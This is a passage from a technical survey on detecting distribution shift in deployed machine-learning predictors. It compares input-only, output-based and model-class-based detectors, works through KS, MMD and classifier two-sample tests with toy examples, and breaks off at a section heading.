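# Detecting distribution shift independently of the predictor's model class

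## Changing inputs, harmful shifts and what independence from the model class means

Machine learning engineers fit a predictor to past examples and then apply it to new inputs. They usually estimate its error rate on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, and that estimate holds only while the new inputs resemble the old ones. In practice, inputs change, for example when a hospital replaces its scanners, fraudsters adopt new tactics or a virus mutates. Researchers call such a change distribution shift (also commonly called dataset shift or concept drift). A shift detector raises an alarm when the data a predictor receives in use no longer match its training data.

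The most direct check would be to compare the predictions with the truth, but true labels are often expensive, and a predictor of future events has to run before the answer exists. For example, the model studied in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether hospital patients will die within 14 days. The usual workaround is to track the data instead, but a detected shift does not show how the model is affected (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*). Many deployed systems have no monitoring plan. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a post-deployment surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food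 and Drug Administration.

### A predictor and three shifts

The predictor f, the trained model in use, maps an input x to a predicted label. The training inputs come from the source distribution P, and the inputs f receives in use come from the deployment distribution Q. The error of f is the probability that its prediction differs from the true label.

A toy problem shows that a change in the inputs is different from a rise in error. Each input is a pair of numbers (x1, x2), drawn uniformly from the unit square. The true label is 1 when x1 exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The predictor applies the same rule with a slightly lower threshold of 0.4, so it errs only when x1 is between 0.4 and 0.5, and its error is 10%. Neither the label nor the prediction depends on x2.

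Suppose one of three shifts occurs. Under shift A, x2 takes values only in the lower half of its range, while x1 stays uniform. Under shift B, the band between 0.4 and 0.5 receives 20% of the inputs instead of 10%, and the other 80% are spread evenly over the rest of the square. Under shift C, the inputs stay the same, but the true threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.7.

Total variation measures how far the inputs have moved. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs, or sup |P(S) − Q(S)| over all sets S. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Under shift A, the largest difference is on the upper half of the square, whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0. Under shift B, the largest difference is on the band, whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

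| Shift | What changes | Total variation between P and Q | Error of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0 | 10% |
| A | x2 stays in its lower half | 0.5 | 10% |
| B | The band from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles its share | 0.1 | 20% |
| C | The true threshold moves to 0.7 | 0 | 30% |

The largest change in the inputs does no damage here, and the worst damage comes with no change in the inputs at all.

### Kinds of shift, and kinds of consequence

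Shifts A and B are covariate shifts, in which the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays fixed. In label shift, the proportions of the labels change while the inputs typical of each label stay fixed. In concept shift, such as shift C, the relation between input and label changes, whether or not the inputs do. Dolin and colleagues give a clinical example of each: a change in patient demographics (covariate shift), the seasonal rise and fall of flu (label shift), and new medical guidelines that alter the link between a patient's data and the label (concept shift).

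Researchers do not use these names consistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, tried to standardise them by linking each name to a causal direction. They use "covariate shift" for problems where the inputs determine the label, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and "prior probability shift" (their term for label shift) for problems where the label determines the inputs, as a disease determines the symptoms. They reserve "concept shift" for a changed relation between inputs and label with unchanged inputs (or, where the label is the cause, unchanged label proportions). They set aside the case where both change because they considered it rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. Researchers who work on data streams use other terms. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*,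 call a changed relation "real drift" and a change in the inputs alone "virtual drift".

None of these names settles whether anyone needs to act. For that, the relevant distinction is between harmful shifts, which raise the predictor's expected error by more than a stated tolerance, and benign shifts, which do not. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, write the benign case as

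R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + ε_tol,

where R_S and R_T are the expected losses of f on source and deployed data (the error rates, if every mistake counts as 1) and ε_tol is the tolerance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise defines harm as an excessive rise above the risk under normal conditions. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, shift A is benign and shifts B and C are harmful. With a tolerance of 15 points, shift B becomes benign too. Somebody has to choose the number, and statistics alone cannot supply it; for medical tools, Dolin and colleagues would set it at the drop in performance that matters clinically.

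Covariate shifts and label shifts can each be harmful or benign. In one simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the inputs start out uniform on a square and then concentrate towards one corner; in another, the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. Both changes are large but benign for a model that separates the classes well on the source data. Podkopaev and Ramdas also doubt that real shifts are purely covariate shifts or purely label shifts. In an epidemic, the prevalence of a disease changes, but its symptoms may also change through mutations or partly effective drugs, and then neither assumption holds.

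Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the predictor. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, give an example of two classifiers trained on different views of the same data, where a single shift leaves the first unaffected and makes the second fail completely. In the toy problem, a predictor with its threshold at exactly 0.5 would make no errors before or after shift B.

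### A changed batch is not the same as an odd input

Shift detection, which compares whole batches of inputs, is easy to confuse with outlier detection (also called out-of-distribution detection), which flags single inputs that would have been very unlikely under P. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) note in *Failing Loudly* that their shift tests cannot show whether any given input is out of place; with only one new input, the problem becomes outlier detection.

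The reverse failure matters more in practice. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) studies medical systems whose data come mostly from one part of the population on which their makers validated them. A screening tool for eye disease might pass its tests on images from many sites and then be used mainly in hospitals with poorer cameras. Every image it receives is of a kind the validation data contained, so an outlier detector has nothing to flag, even though the mix has changed and accuracy may have fallen. Similarly, in Shift A, any single point in the lower half of the square is ordinary, and only the absence of points from the upper half reveals the shift.

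### Level, power and where the threshold comes from

The standard tool for comparing batches is the two-sample test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that P = Q. The test computes a number (the test statistic) that tends to be large when the distributions differ, and raises an alarm if the statistic passes a threshold. The test's level is the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed, and its power is the probability of an alarm when a given change has occurred.

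A crude monitor for the toy problem makes the two quantities concrete. Suppose an engineer knows that the band from 0.4 to 0.5 should hold 10% of the inputs, collects 100 deployed inputs, and raises an alarm if 16 or more of them fall in the band. Without any shift this happens about 4% of the time, so the level is 4%. Under shift B it happens about 87% of the time. Under shift A the power is no better than the level, because x1 behaves just as it did before. Power, in other words, always refers to a particular change, and a test with high power against one shift may be blind to another. (The engineer here also had the good fortune to know which band to watch.)

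For more complicated statistics, testers often find the threshold from data. In a permutation test, they pool the two samples, shuffle at random which input belongs to which sample, and recompute the statistic many times. If P = Q, the original grouping was arbitrary, so the original value should look like a typical shuffled one. A value above 95% of the shuffled ones justifies an alarm at the 5% level. Alternatively, testers can resample the source data. They draw many batches from held-out source inputs, run the whole procedure on each, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, do this with 100 batches. They have little choice, because their statistic comes from models trained on the batch under test, which breaks the independence that textbook thresholds assume. Another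 advantage of resampling is that engineers can finish it before deployment.

A test's significance level limits the chance of a false alarm for one test on one batch. A team that tests 100 independent batches at the 5% level has a more than 99% chance of at least one false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore use sequential tests, which bound the probability of any false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

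What counts as a false alarm depends on the null hypothesis. Dolin and colleagues distinguish between whether the data have changed and whether performance has dropped by more than the tolerance. They propose testing for a change in the data first, and testing performance only if that test detects one. An alarm about shift A is correct for the first question but false for the second, and much of the disagreement over detectors depends on which question a critic has in mind.

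### Three meanings of independence

The model class is the set of functions from which the engineers chose f, such as all linear classifiers or all functions a given neural network architecture can represent. The VC dimension measures the richness of a class of two-label classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of points that members of the class can label in every possible way. Threshold rules of the form "predict 1 when x1 exceeds t" have VC dimension 1, and straight-line classifiers in the plane have VC dimension 3.

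Many authors describe their detectors as model-independent or model-agnostic, but they do not all mean the same thing. The input-only test is the most independent because it never uses the predictor. Its result would not change if engineers replaced a neural network with a decision tree. Sethi and Kantardzic attribute the many false alarms of such tests to this independence, since whether a change matters depends on the classifier as well as the data.

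An output-based test needs only the outputs of the predictor f, or its errors where labels exist. The result can change when f changes, but it doesn't depend on f's model class, so two predictors that give identical outputs get identical results. Khan and Sadaoui call detectors that monitor a classifier's performance independent of specific algorithms in this sense, and Podkopaev and Ramdas offer a method for any black-box model in the same sense. Black box shift detection, one of the methods that Rabanser and colleagues compared, is also independent in this way. It applies a two-sample test to the predictions f(x) instead of the inputs x and needs no labels from deployment.

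A class-based test is independent in a much weaker sense. Its procedure may work for any model class, but its result depends on the class, so the same predictor can pass as a member of one class and fail as a member of another. For example, Ginsberg and colleagues call a covariate shift harmful with respect to a class if the class contains two or more models that all do well on the source data and are more likely to disagree with each other on an input from Q than on one from P.

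Whether shift A counts as harmful depends on the model class. If the class contains only thresholds on x1, the shift is harmless, because the distribution of x1 has not changed and so no pair of models can disagree more often after the shift. If the class contains all straight lines, it includes the true rule and a slanted rule whose boundary runs from x1 = 0.4 at the bottom of the square to x1 = 0.5 at the top. These two rules disagree on 5% of source inputs and on 7.5% of inputs after shift A, so the shift counts as harmful. The predictor f belongs to both classes, and its error is 10% before and after the shift.

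Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, found that whether any model in a class can do well both before and after a shift similarly depends on the class. A change in the inputs alone can rule out such a model for linear regression and support vector machines, but not for nearest-neighbour methods and decision trees. This is because a flexible class can include a function that fits both the old and new regions, whereas the best straight line through a curve tilts as the data move along it. In a later survey, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) describe the connection between a model's loss and a change in the relation between input and label as vague and heavily dependent on the model class.

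Some detectors don't fit neatly into any one of these senses. Sethi and Kantardzic describe their method as model independent. It counts the inputs that fall in the classifier's margin, the region near the decision boundary where the classifier is unsure. A support vector machine has a built-in margin. For classifiers without one, such as decision trees, they substitute an ensemble trained on random subsets of the features. The method therefore runs with any classifier, but what it counts is not always a property of a single deployed model.

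### Four requirements that do not sit easily together

Ginsberg and colleagues say a shift detector should be sample-efficient (it needs only a small number of inputs), informed (it detects shifts relevant to the domain and the learning algorithm), model-agnostic (it works regardless of the predictor's function class) and statistically sound (it finds true shifts and rarely raises false alarms). The trade-off between needing few samples and raising few false alarms is familiar in statistics. A less familiar conflict is between being informed and being model-agnostic. If relevance depends on the learning algorithm, the same change in the inputs must sometimes count as a shift for one learner and not for another, so the detector's result cannot be the same for every model class.

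An input-only test is fully model-agnostic, but it therefore uses no information about the predictor f. An output-based test takes account of f but not of the other functions the learner could equally well have chosen. The Detectron accounts for those alternatives by training rival models to disagree with f on the new inputs. It is model-agnostic only as a general procedure, because although it has been run with both neural networks and boosted decision trees, the rivals must come from f's own model class.

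Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that the test's result depends on the model class. In their example, the true boundary is a quadratic curve, and one new batch of inputs lies close to the training data while another lies further away. Linear rivals cannot disagree with f on either batch, quadratic rivals can disagree only on the distant one, and polynomial rivals of degree three or more can disagree on both. They accept that their test may miss harmful shifts when the class is too simple, and call this unavoidable. They add that such a simple model would often do badly on the source data too and would seldom be deployed. This is a fair reply for overly simple models, but it does not address very rich classes, for which almost any movement of the inputs can count as harmful.

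Rahul Krishnan, a co-author of that paper, later worked with Nguyen and colleagues on a revised list of requirements. Under this list, a monitor should work on unlabelled inputs, need no training data once deployed, and detect harmful shifts from few samples without flagging harmless ones. Model-agnosticism is no longer on the list. Their method is still model-agnostic in a limited sense, since it works with any model whose feature extractor can be trained by gradient descent, which rules out ordinary decision trees.

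Researchers have responded to these difficulties in five main ways. Some compare only the inputs, so any change can trigger an alarm, including harmless ones such as shift A. Others look only for differences that members of the model class can express, and would ignore shift A if the class contained only thresholds on x1. A third group treats f as a black box and tests whether its predictions follow the same distribution on deployed inputs as on source inputs. A fourth finds models that do about as well as f on the source data and raises an alarm when their predictions differ from f's unusually often on the new inputs. Researchers who can obtain labels measure the predictor's errors directly, and only this approach can catch shift C.

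## The case for comparing the inputs alone

An input-only test doesn't use the predictor f, so engineers can replace f and keep the monitor, with the same threshold and reference sample of source inputs. One monitor can also serve every model that uses the same data. A hospital that runs five models on its chest X-rays needs only one test, and has one false-alarm rate to manage instead of five. But if the engineers retrain f on newer data, they must also replace the reference sample, because the old one no longer resembles the training data.

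The other main argument is that a classifier discards information that does not help with its task, so a monitor that relies on the classifier's outputs loses that information too. In the toy problem, suppose that every input with x1 above 0.4 moves into the band between 0.4 and 0.5. The predictor f still outputs 1 for 60% of inputs, so a test on the outputs would find nothing unusual, even though all of those predictions are now wrong. A test on x1 would easily detect the change, because the share of inputs with x1 above 0.5 has fallen from 50% to zero.

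Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, found that tests on a model's outputs can miss changes in real images. When they changed the proportion of women in sets of chest X-rays, a test on the outputs of a pneumonia classifier detected fewer than 5% of the changes. When they changed the mix of scanners in sets of 250 mammography exams, a test on the outputs detected 25% of the changes, while tests on image features detected at least 80%, provided the features came from a trained network. However, the output-based tests detected changes in the prevalence of disease more reliably than the feature-based tests did.

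Some shifts are out of reach altogether. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, measure shifts with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are the same. The divergence for inputs and labels together splits into two parts:

KL(inputs and labels) = KL(inputs) + KL(labels given inputs).

An input-only test addresses the first part. Shift C affects only the second, which takes labels from deployment to estimate.

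Computing the total variation between source and deployed inputs directly from samples does not work as a test for shift when the inputs are continuous. No deployed input exactly repeats a source input, so the set of deployed points contains 100% of the deployed sample and none of the source sample, and the estimate is 1 even when P = Q. Practical tests avoid this by comparing the samples on a smaller collection of sets or functions. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) explains that this collection must be rich enough to reveal any difference between P and Q, yet restricted enough for the estimate to converge quickly as the samples grow.

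### Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, one feature at a time

The simplest approach tests each feature separately. For a single feature, let F_P(z) be the share of source inputs whose value is at most z, and F_Q(z) the same share for deployed inputs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = sup |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)| over all values z.

Under shift A, half of the source inputs but all of the deployed inputs have x2 at or below 0.5, so D for x2 is 0.5. Under shift B, the largest gap for x1 is only 0.056, at x1 = 0.5, where the share of inputs at or below that value rises from 50% to 55.6%.

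The chance of a false alarm grows with each feature tested. The Bonferroni correction limits it by running each of K tests at level α/K, where α is the overall level. The probability that at least one test gives a false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, so it stays at or below α however the features are related. Rabanser and colleagues chose this correction because they could not assume anything about how their features depended on each other. The correction becomes strict when there are many features. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, consists of 3,072 numbers, so at an overall level of 5% the test on any one of them would need a p-value below about 0.000016 to trigger an alarm.

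The toy problem has only two features. With 100 inputs in each sample, the corrected threshold for D is about 0.21, so the test almost always detects shift A and rarely detects shift B. Each sample would need about 1,400 inputs before the threshold fell to shift B's true gap of 0.056. The engineer who knew which band to watch needed only 100 inputs.

Testing features separately also misses any change in how they relate to each other. Suppose x2 becomes an exact copy of x1. Each feature is still uniform between 0 and 1, so both KS tests reject no more often than they would without a shift. But every deployed input now lies on the diagonal of the square, where source inputs have probability zero, so the total variation is at its maximum of 1.

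Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, tested a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish e-commerce company. They compared the features together with an artificial label, into which they injected known changes. The KS tests with Bonferroni correction raised an alarm at every point in the stream, with or without an injected change, because two identifier columns gave a D of about 0.20 throughout. The injected changes gave only about 0.06. Pullu and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the number of distinct identifiers (5.9 million in one column) or a difference in how they had sampled the reference and current rows. They suggest removing such columns or matching the sampling. Either way, someone who understands the data has to intervene before the test is useful.

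### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features at once. It starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two inputs. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which equals 1 when x and y are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. (Formally, a kernel must be positive definite, which means that its similarities are inner products in some space of functions.)

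The kernel turns each distribution into a function called its mean embedding. The mean embedding of P, written μ_P(t), is the average similarity between the point t and an input drawn from P. The MMD is the distance between μ_P and μ_Q in the kernel's function space. It also equals the largest difference between the averages under P and under Q that any function of norm at most 1 in that space can produce. Gretton and colleagues show that its square needs only average similarities:

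MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. If P = Q, two inputs from the same sample are on average no more alike than two inputs from different samples, and the terms cancel.

To estimate MMD² from m source inputs and n deployed inputs, testers replace each expectation with an average over pairs:

MMD²ᵤ = [sum of k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over i ≠ j] / m(m − 1) + [sum of k(yᵢ, yⱼ) over i ≠ j] / n(n − 1) − 2 [sum of k(xᵢ, yⱼ) over all i, j] / mn.

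The first two sums leave out each input's similarity to itself, because including it would bias the estimate upwards. The unbiased estimate can be negative, although the true MMD² cannot.

Suppose the source sample is 0, 1 and 2, and the deployed sample is 3, 4 and 5. The Laplace kernel k(x, y) = 2^(−|x − y|) keeps the arithmetic simple because it halves the similarity for each unit of distance. The three pairs within the source sample have similarities 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, with an average of 0.417, and the deployed sample has the same average. The nine pairs between the samples have similarities from 1/2 (for 2 and 3) to 1/32 (for 0 and 5), with an average of 0.170. The estimate is therefore 0.417 + 0.417 − 2 × 0.170 = 0.493.

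This number means little on its own, so the next step is a permutation test. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six numbers count as the source sample. Three of those 20 choices are shown here.

| Source sample | Deployed sample | Average similarity within source | Average similarity within deployed | Average similarity between samples | Estimate of MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.170 | 0.493 |
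| 0, 1, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.198 | 0.417 | 0.243 | 0.128 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.323 | −0.271 |

Only the original grouping and the one with the two samples swapped reach 0.493, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. This is the smallest p-value possible with three points on each side, so a test at the 5% level can never detect a shift. With four points on each side there are 70 groupings, and the smallest possible p-value falls to about 3%. Realistic samples have too many groupings to list, so testers draw B of them at random. If b of these give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). The added 1 counts the original grouping.

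MMD's main theoretical attraction is that, with a suitable kernel, it is zero only if P = Q. Such kernels, called characteristic, include the Gaussian and Laplace kernels. Gretton and colleagues prove the property for inputs in a bounded region as follows. Two distributions are identical if every continuous function has the same average under both. The functions in a Gaussian kernel's space can approximate any continuous function to within any error ε. If the MMD is zero, every function in the space has the same average under P and Q, so the two averages of any continuous function differ by at most 2ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the two averages must be equal.

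Some kernels lack this property. The functions in the space of a polynomial kernel of degree two are quadratic, so their averages depend only on means, variances and correlations. Such a kernel cannot distinguish a Gaussian distribution from a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, although the Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. A Gaussian kernel can distinguish them, and the difference μ_P(t) − μ_Q(t), called the witness function, shows where they differ. A Gaussian kernel on the pair (x1, x2) would also detect the shift that makes x2 a copy of x1.

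For any fixed difference between P and Q, the power of the test approaches 100% as the samples grow, but no test has good power against every difference at a given sample size. Gretton and colleagues give an example in which Q consists of m² points drawn from P, each with equal probability. Q differs from P because it is confined to a finite list of points. But more than 60% of the time, a sample of m inputs from Q contains no repeats, and then it looks exactly like a sample from P.

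Computing the similarity of every pair also takes a lot of computation as the number of rows grows. Pullu and colleagues used random Fourier features, an approximation that replaces the kernel with averages of a fixed number of random waves, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of rows instead of its square. With a threshold set on data without injected changes, this method detected about 80% of the larger changes they injected and none of the smallest, with false alarms 3% of the time.

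### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

In a classifier two-sample test, testers train a new classifier to guess whether an input comes from the source or from deployment. This classifier has nothing to do with the predictor f. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure:

1. Label the source inputs 0 and an equal number of deployed inputs 1.
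2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Compare this accuracy with what guessing would achieve.

If P = Q, there is nothing to learn, and each held-out guess is right with probability 1/2. The number of correct guesses then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in fair coin tosses. With 100 held-out inputs, 59 or more correct guesses occur by chance about 4% of the time, so a test at the 5% level can use 59 as its threshold.

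The accuracy has a direct meaning. With samples of equal size, the best possible classifier achieves 1/2 plus half the total variation. Under shift A, the best rule is to guess "deployed" whenever x2 is below 0.5. This is right for every deployed input and half of the source inputs, or 75% overall. Under shift B, the best rule guesses "deployed" only inside the band, and is right 55% of the time. Lopez-Paz and Oquab approximate the power of the test by

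power ≈ Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)),

where ε is the classifier's accuracy minus 1/2, n is the number of held-out inputs, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. With 100 held-out inputs and the best rule for each shift, the power is above 99% for shift A and about 26% for shift B.

The main drawback is the need to hold out data. With 200 inputs from each side and half of the 400 used for training, the test has 41% power against shift B, even if the classifier learns the best rule perfectly. It would have 64% power if the testers already knew the rule and could use all 400 inputs for the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a flexible classifier can learn subtler differences but needs more training data, which leaves fewer inputs for the test. Without the split, accuracy measured on the training data would be high even when P = Q, because a flexible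 classifier can memorise which sample each input came from.

Counting right and wrong guesses also wastes information, since a confident correct guess counts the same as a lucky one. The testers must train a new classifier for every batch too, which Roschewitz and colleagues considered impractical for continuous monitoring. But unlike a bare p-value, the test gives engineers examples of what has changed, namely the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to deployment.

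### Kernels that learn what to compare

A fixed kernel applies the same notion of similarity everywhere. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, illustrate the weakness of this with data in nine clusters. The centres of the clusters are the same in P and Q. In P every cluster is round, while in Q each is stretched in its own way. A Gaussian kernel measures distance equally in all directions, so it needs many samples to detect the difference. Liu and colleagues instead learn a kernel from the data:

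k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y).

Here φ is a neural network that extracts features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the original inputs, and ε is a small positive number (unrelated to the ε in the classifier test).

The network's training objective is the ratio MMD²/σ₁, where σ₁ measures how much the estimate of MMD² varies from sample to sample when P and Q differ. Maximising MMD² alone would be a mistake. Multiplying the kernel by 100 multiplies MMD² by 100 without making the test any better, because the noise grows by the same factor. The ratio does not change under such rescaling, and it has a direct link to power. For large samples of size n, the power is approximately

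Φ(√n × MMD²/σ₁ − r/(√n × σ₁)),

where r is the alarm threshold for n times the estimate. As n grows, the first term dominates, so the kernel with the largest ratio gives the most powerful test.

As with the classifier test, the testers must split the data. They train the kernel on one part, then hold it fixed and run the permutation test on the other. If they used the same data for both, they would have to retrain the network for every permutation. The terms with ε and q keep the kernel characteristic even if training goes badly, so the test can still detect any difference given enough data.

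The classifier test is a special case of the MMD test. If the kernel equals 1/4 when a classifier assigns both inputs to one particular sample, and 0 otherwise, the MMD equals the absolute difference between the classifier's accuracy and 1/2. A learned kernel is more flexible because training fixes only the features, and the test data determine how to weight them.

CIFAR-10.1, a hard case for such tests, contains about 2,000 photographs that other researchers collected to resemble CIFAR-10 as closely as they could. Image classifiers do substantially worse on it than on CIFAR-10, but a classifier test by its creators had found no significant difference between the two sets of images. The learned kernel detected a difference in 74% of runs, compared with 32% for a Gaussian kernel with a tuned bandwidth. This supports comparing the inputs alone, since the test used neither labels nor any of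 the classifiers whose accuracy had dropped.

English, Lai and colleagues (2026) present a newer test in *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference*. It uses the kind of network behind image generators, which learns to remove noise from data. They prove that the ideal noise removers for P and Q are identical if P and Q are the same, and differ at every noise level if they are not. The test compares the errors of the learned noise removers on held-out data and sets the threshold by permutation, so a poorly trained network reduces power but does not cause extra false alarms. In their experiments, the test had up to 33 percentage points more power than the best existing test with the same total amount of data.

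### Reducing images and text before the test

Tests on raw pixels lose power because images have so many pixels, and text has no natural numerical form. Testers therefore usually apply a function φ that turns each input into a short list of numbers, and compare the distributions of φ(x). Rabanser and colleagues tried several such functions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the source data vary most and keeps only the input's position along them. For CIFAR-10, 32 directions account for about 80% of the variance. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, and the test uses the compressed version. A random projection takes randomly weighted sums of the features.

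A fixed reduction φ does not cause false alarms, because if P = Q then φ(x) has the same distribution in both samples. But it can hide real changes. If φ gives two different inputs the same value, a shift that replaces one with the other leaves the distribution of φ(x) unchanged, so no test on φ(x) can detect it. In the toy problem, a reduction that keeps only x1 hides shift A completely. A characteristic kernel does not help, because it guarantees only that the test can detect any change in the distribution of φ(x). That covers every change in the inputs only if φ never maps two inputs to the same value.

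Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden shifts are easy to construct, but speculate that they are "exceedingly unlikely" unless an adversary creates them. There are reasons to doubt this. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2022), in *Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection*, point out that tests on single features miss changes in the correlations between features, and that PCA misses changes in the directions with little variance, whatever test statistic is used. Random projections can in principle detect any change (for data in a bounded region), but did poorly with many features. The changes in the proportion of women in the chest X-ray study were not adversarial either, and the classifier's output, which is itself a reduction of the input, hid more than 95% of them.

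Many testers now use large pretrained networks, which convert an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Roschewitz and colleagues compared embeddings from several image networks, including RetFound, a foundation model for retinal images, and some networks trained without labels. Detection rates depended heavily on the network. The researchers recommend networks trained without labels, reasoning that a network trained for a specific task retains mainly what matters for that task.

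Researchers apply the same idea to text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses sentence embeddings to monitor queries to a language model for attempts to copy it. Each query in such an attack may look ordinary, so the detector compares a whole window of queries with normal traffic. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) compares embeddings from inside a language model using a simpler statistic than MMD. It counts the reference points whose nearest neighbour is another reference point.

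Researchers disagree about which model should supply the embedding. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) favours the monitored language model's own representation of the text, because a separate embedding model might represent it differently. This is reasonable for finding changes that affect that model, but it makes the test depend on the predictor, which input-only tests were meant to avoid. Some evaluations of standard monitoring software have the same dependence, though it is less visible. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) ran KS, MMD and other tests on aerial photographs, but took the features from the classifier they were monitoring. If they retrained that classifier, the features would change and they would have to recalibrate the tests. A monitor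 can keep working after the predictor is retrained, or serve several models, only if its embedding is separate from the predictor.

### Is the comparison neutral?

An input-only test does not depend on the predictor, but it is still more sensitive to some changes than to others, and even the units of measurement can affect which changes it detects. Suppose that x1 and x2 are both lengths of up to one metre, but the engineers record x1 in centimetres and x2 in metres. A common rule, which Rabanser and colleagues followed, sets the bandwidth σ of a Gaussian kernel from the median distance between inputs. Here that distance is about 29, and nearly all of it comes from x1. If σ is 29, a difference of half a metre in x2 lowers the similarity of two inputs by only about 0.015%. Shift A, the largest of the three original shifts, therefore has almost no effect on the test statistic. If both features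 were in metres, the test would detect it easily.

Engineers can keep features with larger spreads from dominating the comparison by rescaling every feature to have the same spread, but this treats all features as equally important. KS tests don't need rescaling because they depend only on the order of the values, but they miss changes in how features relate to each other. The choice of kernel can also affect false alarms. In the high-dimensional experiments of *Online detection of distributional changes for time series in metric spaces* (2026), smoother kernels kept the false-alarm rate closer to its intended level.

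Embeddings are also more sensitive to some shifts than to others, but this bias is harder to see. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) compares two widely used image networks, CLIP and DINOv2, and finds groups of images that DINOv2 separates and CLIP does not. A shift from one such group to another would be easier to detect with DINOv2. But in *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026), DINOv2 embeddings were much better for finding images with the same content than images in the same style, so a test based on them may be slow to detect a change in style.

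A negative result is difficult to interpret when the inputs are compared through an embedding. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) uses an image embedding to compare CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-5m, a set of artificial images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10. It found a relatively small difference, which it attributes to the quality of the generator. That may be right, but the difference would also be small if the embedding discarded the traces the generator leaves in its images.

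Experiments that vary the components of a test support the same conclusion. Hinder and colleagues found that the choice of distance measure made little difference, but the method of summarising the data beforehand did matter. In the aerial photographs, one test detected the change reliably from windows of 16 images while another needed far more, and the results also varied with the network that supplied the features. English and colleagues found that the best version of their own test depended on the type of data. Testers can guard against a poor choice by combining several kernels or embeddings, but each addition makes the test less sensitive to any one kind of change.

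The guarantee for characteristic kernels still matters because it ensures that enough data will reveal any change in the inputs. But data is limited in deployment, so the functions a detector can use determine which changes it finds first. KS tests use thresholds on single features, MMD uses the functions to which the kernel gives the most weight, and a classifier test uses whatever functions the classifier can learn. An input-only test is therefore independent of the predictor's model class, but it still depends on its own class of functions. Since testers have to choose some class anyway, they need a reason not to choose the predictor's, which is at least connected to the errors they want to avoid.

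## The case for testing only differences that the model class can express

The obvious choice of comparison functions is the class from which the engineers chose the predictor. If they would deploy only thresholds on x1, changes in x2 cannot affect predictions, so the detector can ignore shift A. The comparison also needs fewer samples when the class is small.

Researchers have used this idea to prove bounds on the predictor's error, which input-only tests do not provide. However, the proofs rely on an assumption about the labels that a detector cannot check without labels.

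### The A-distance

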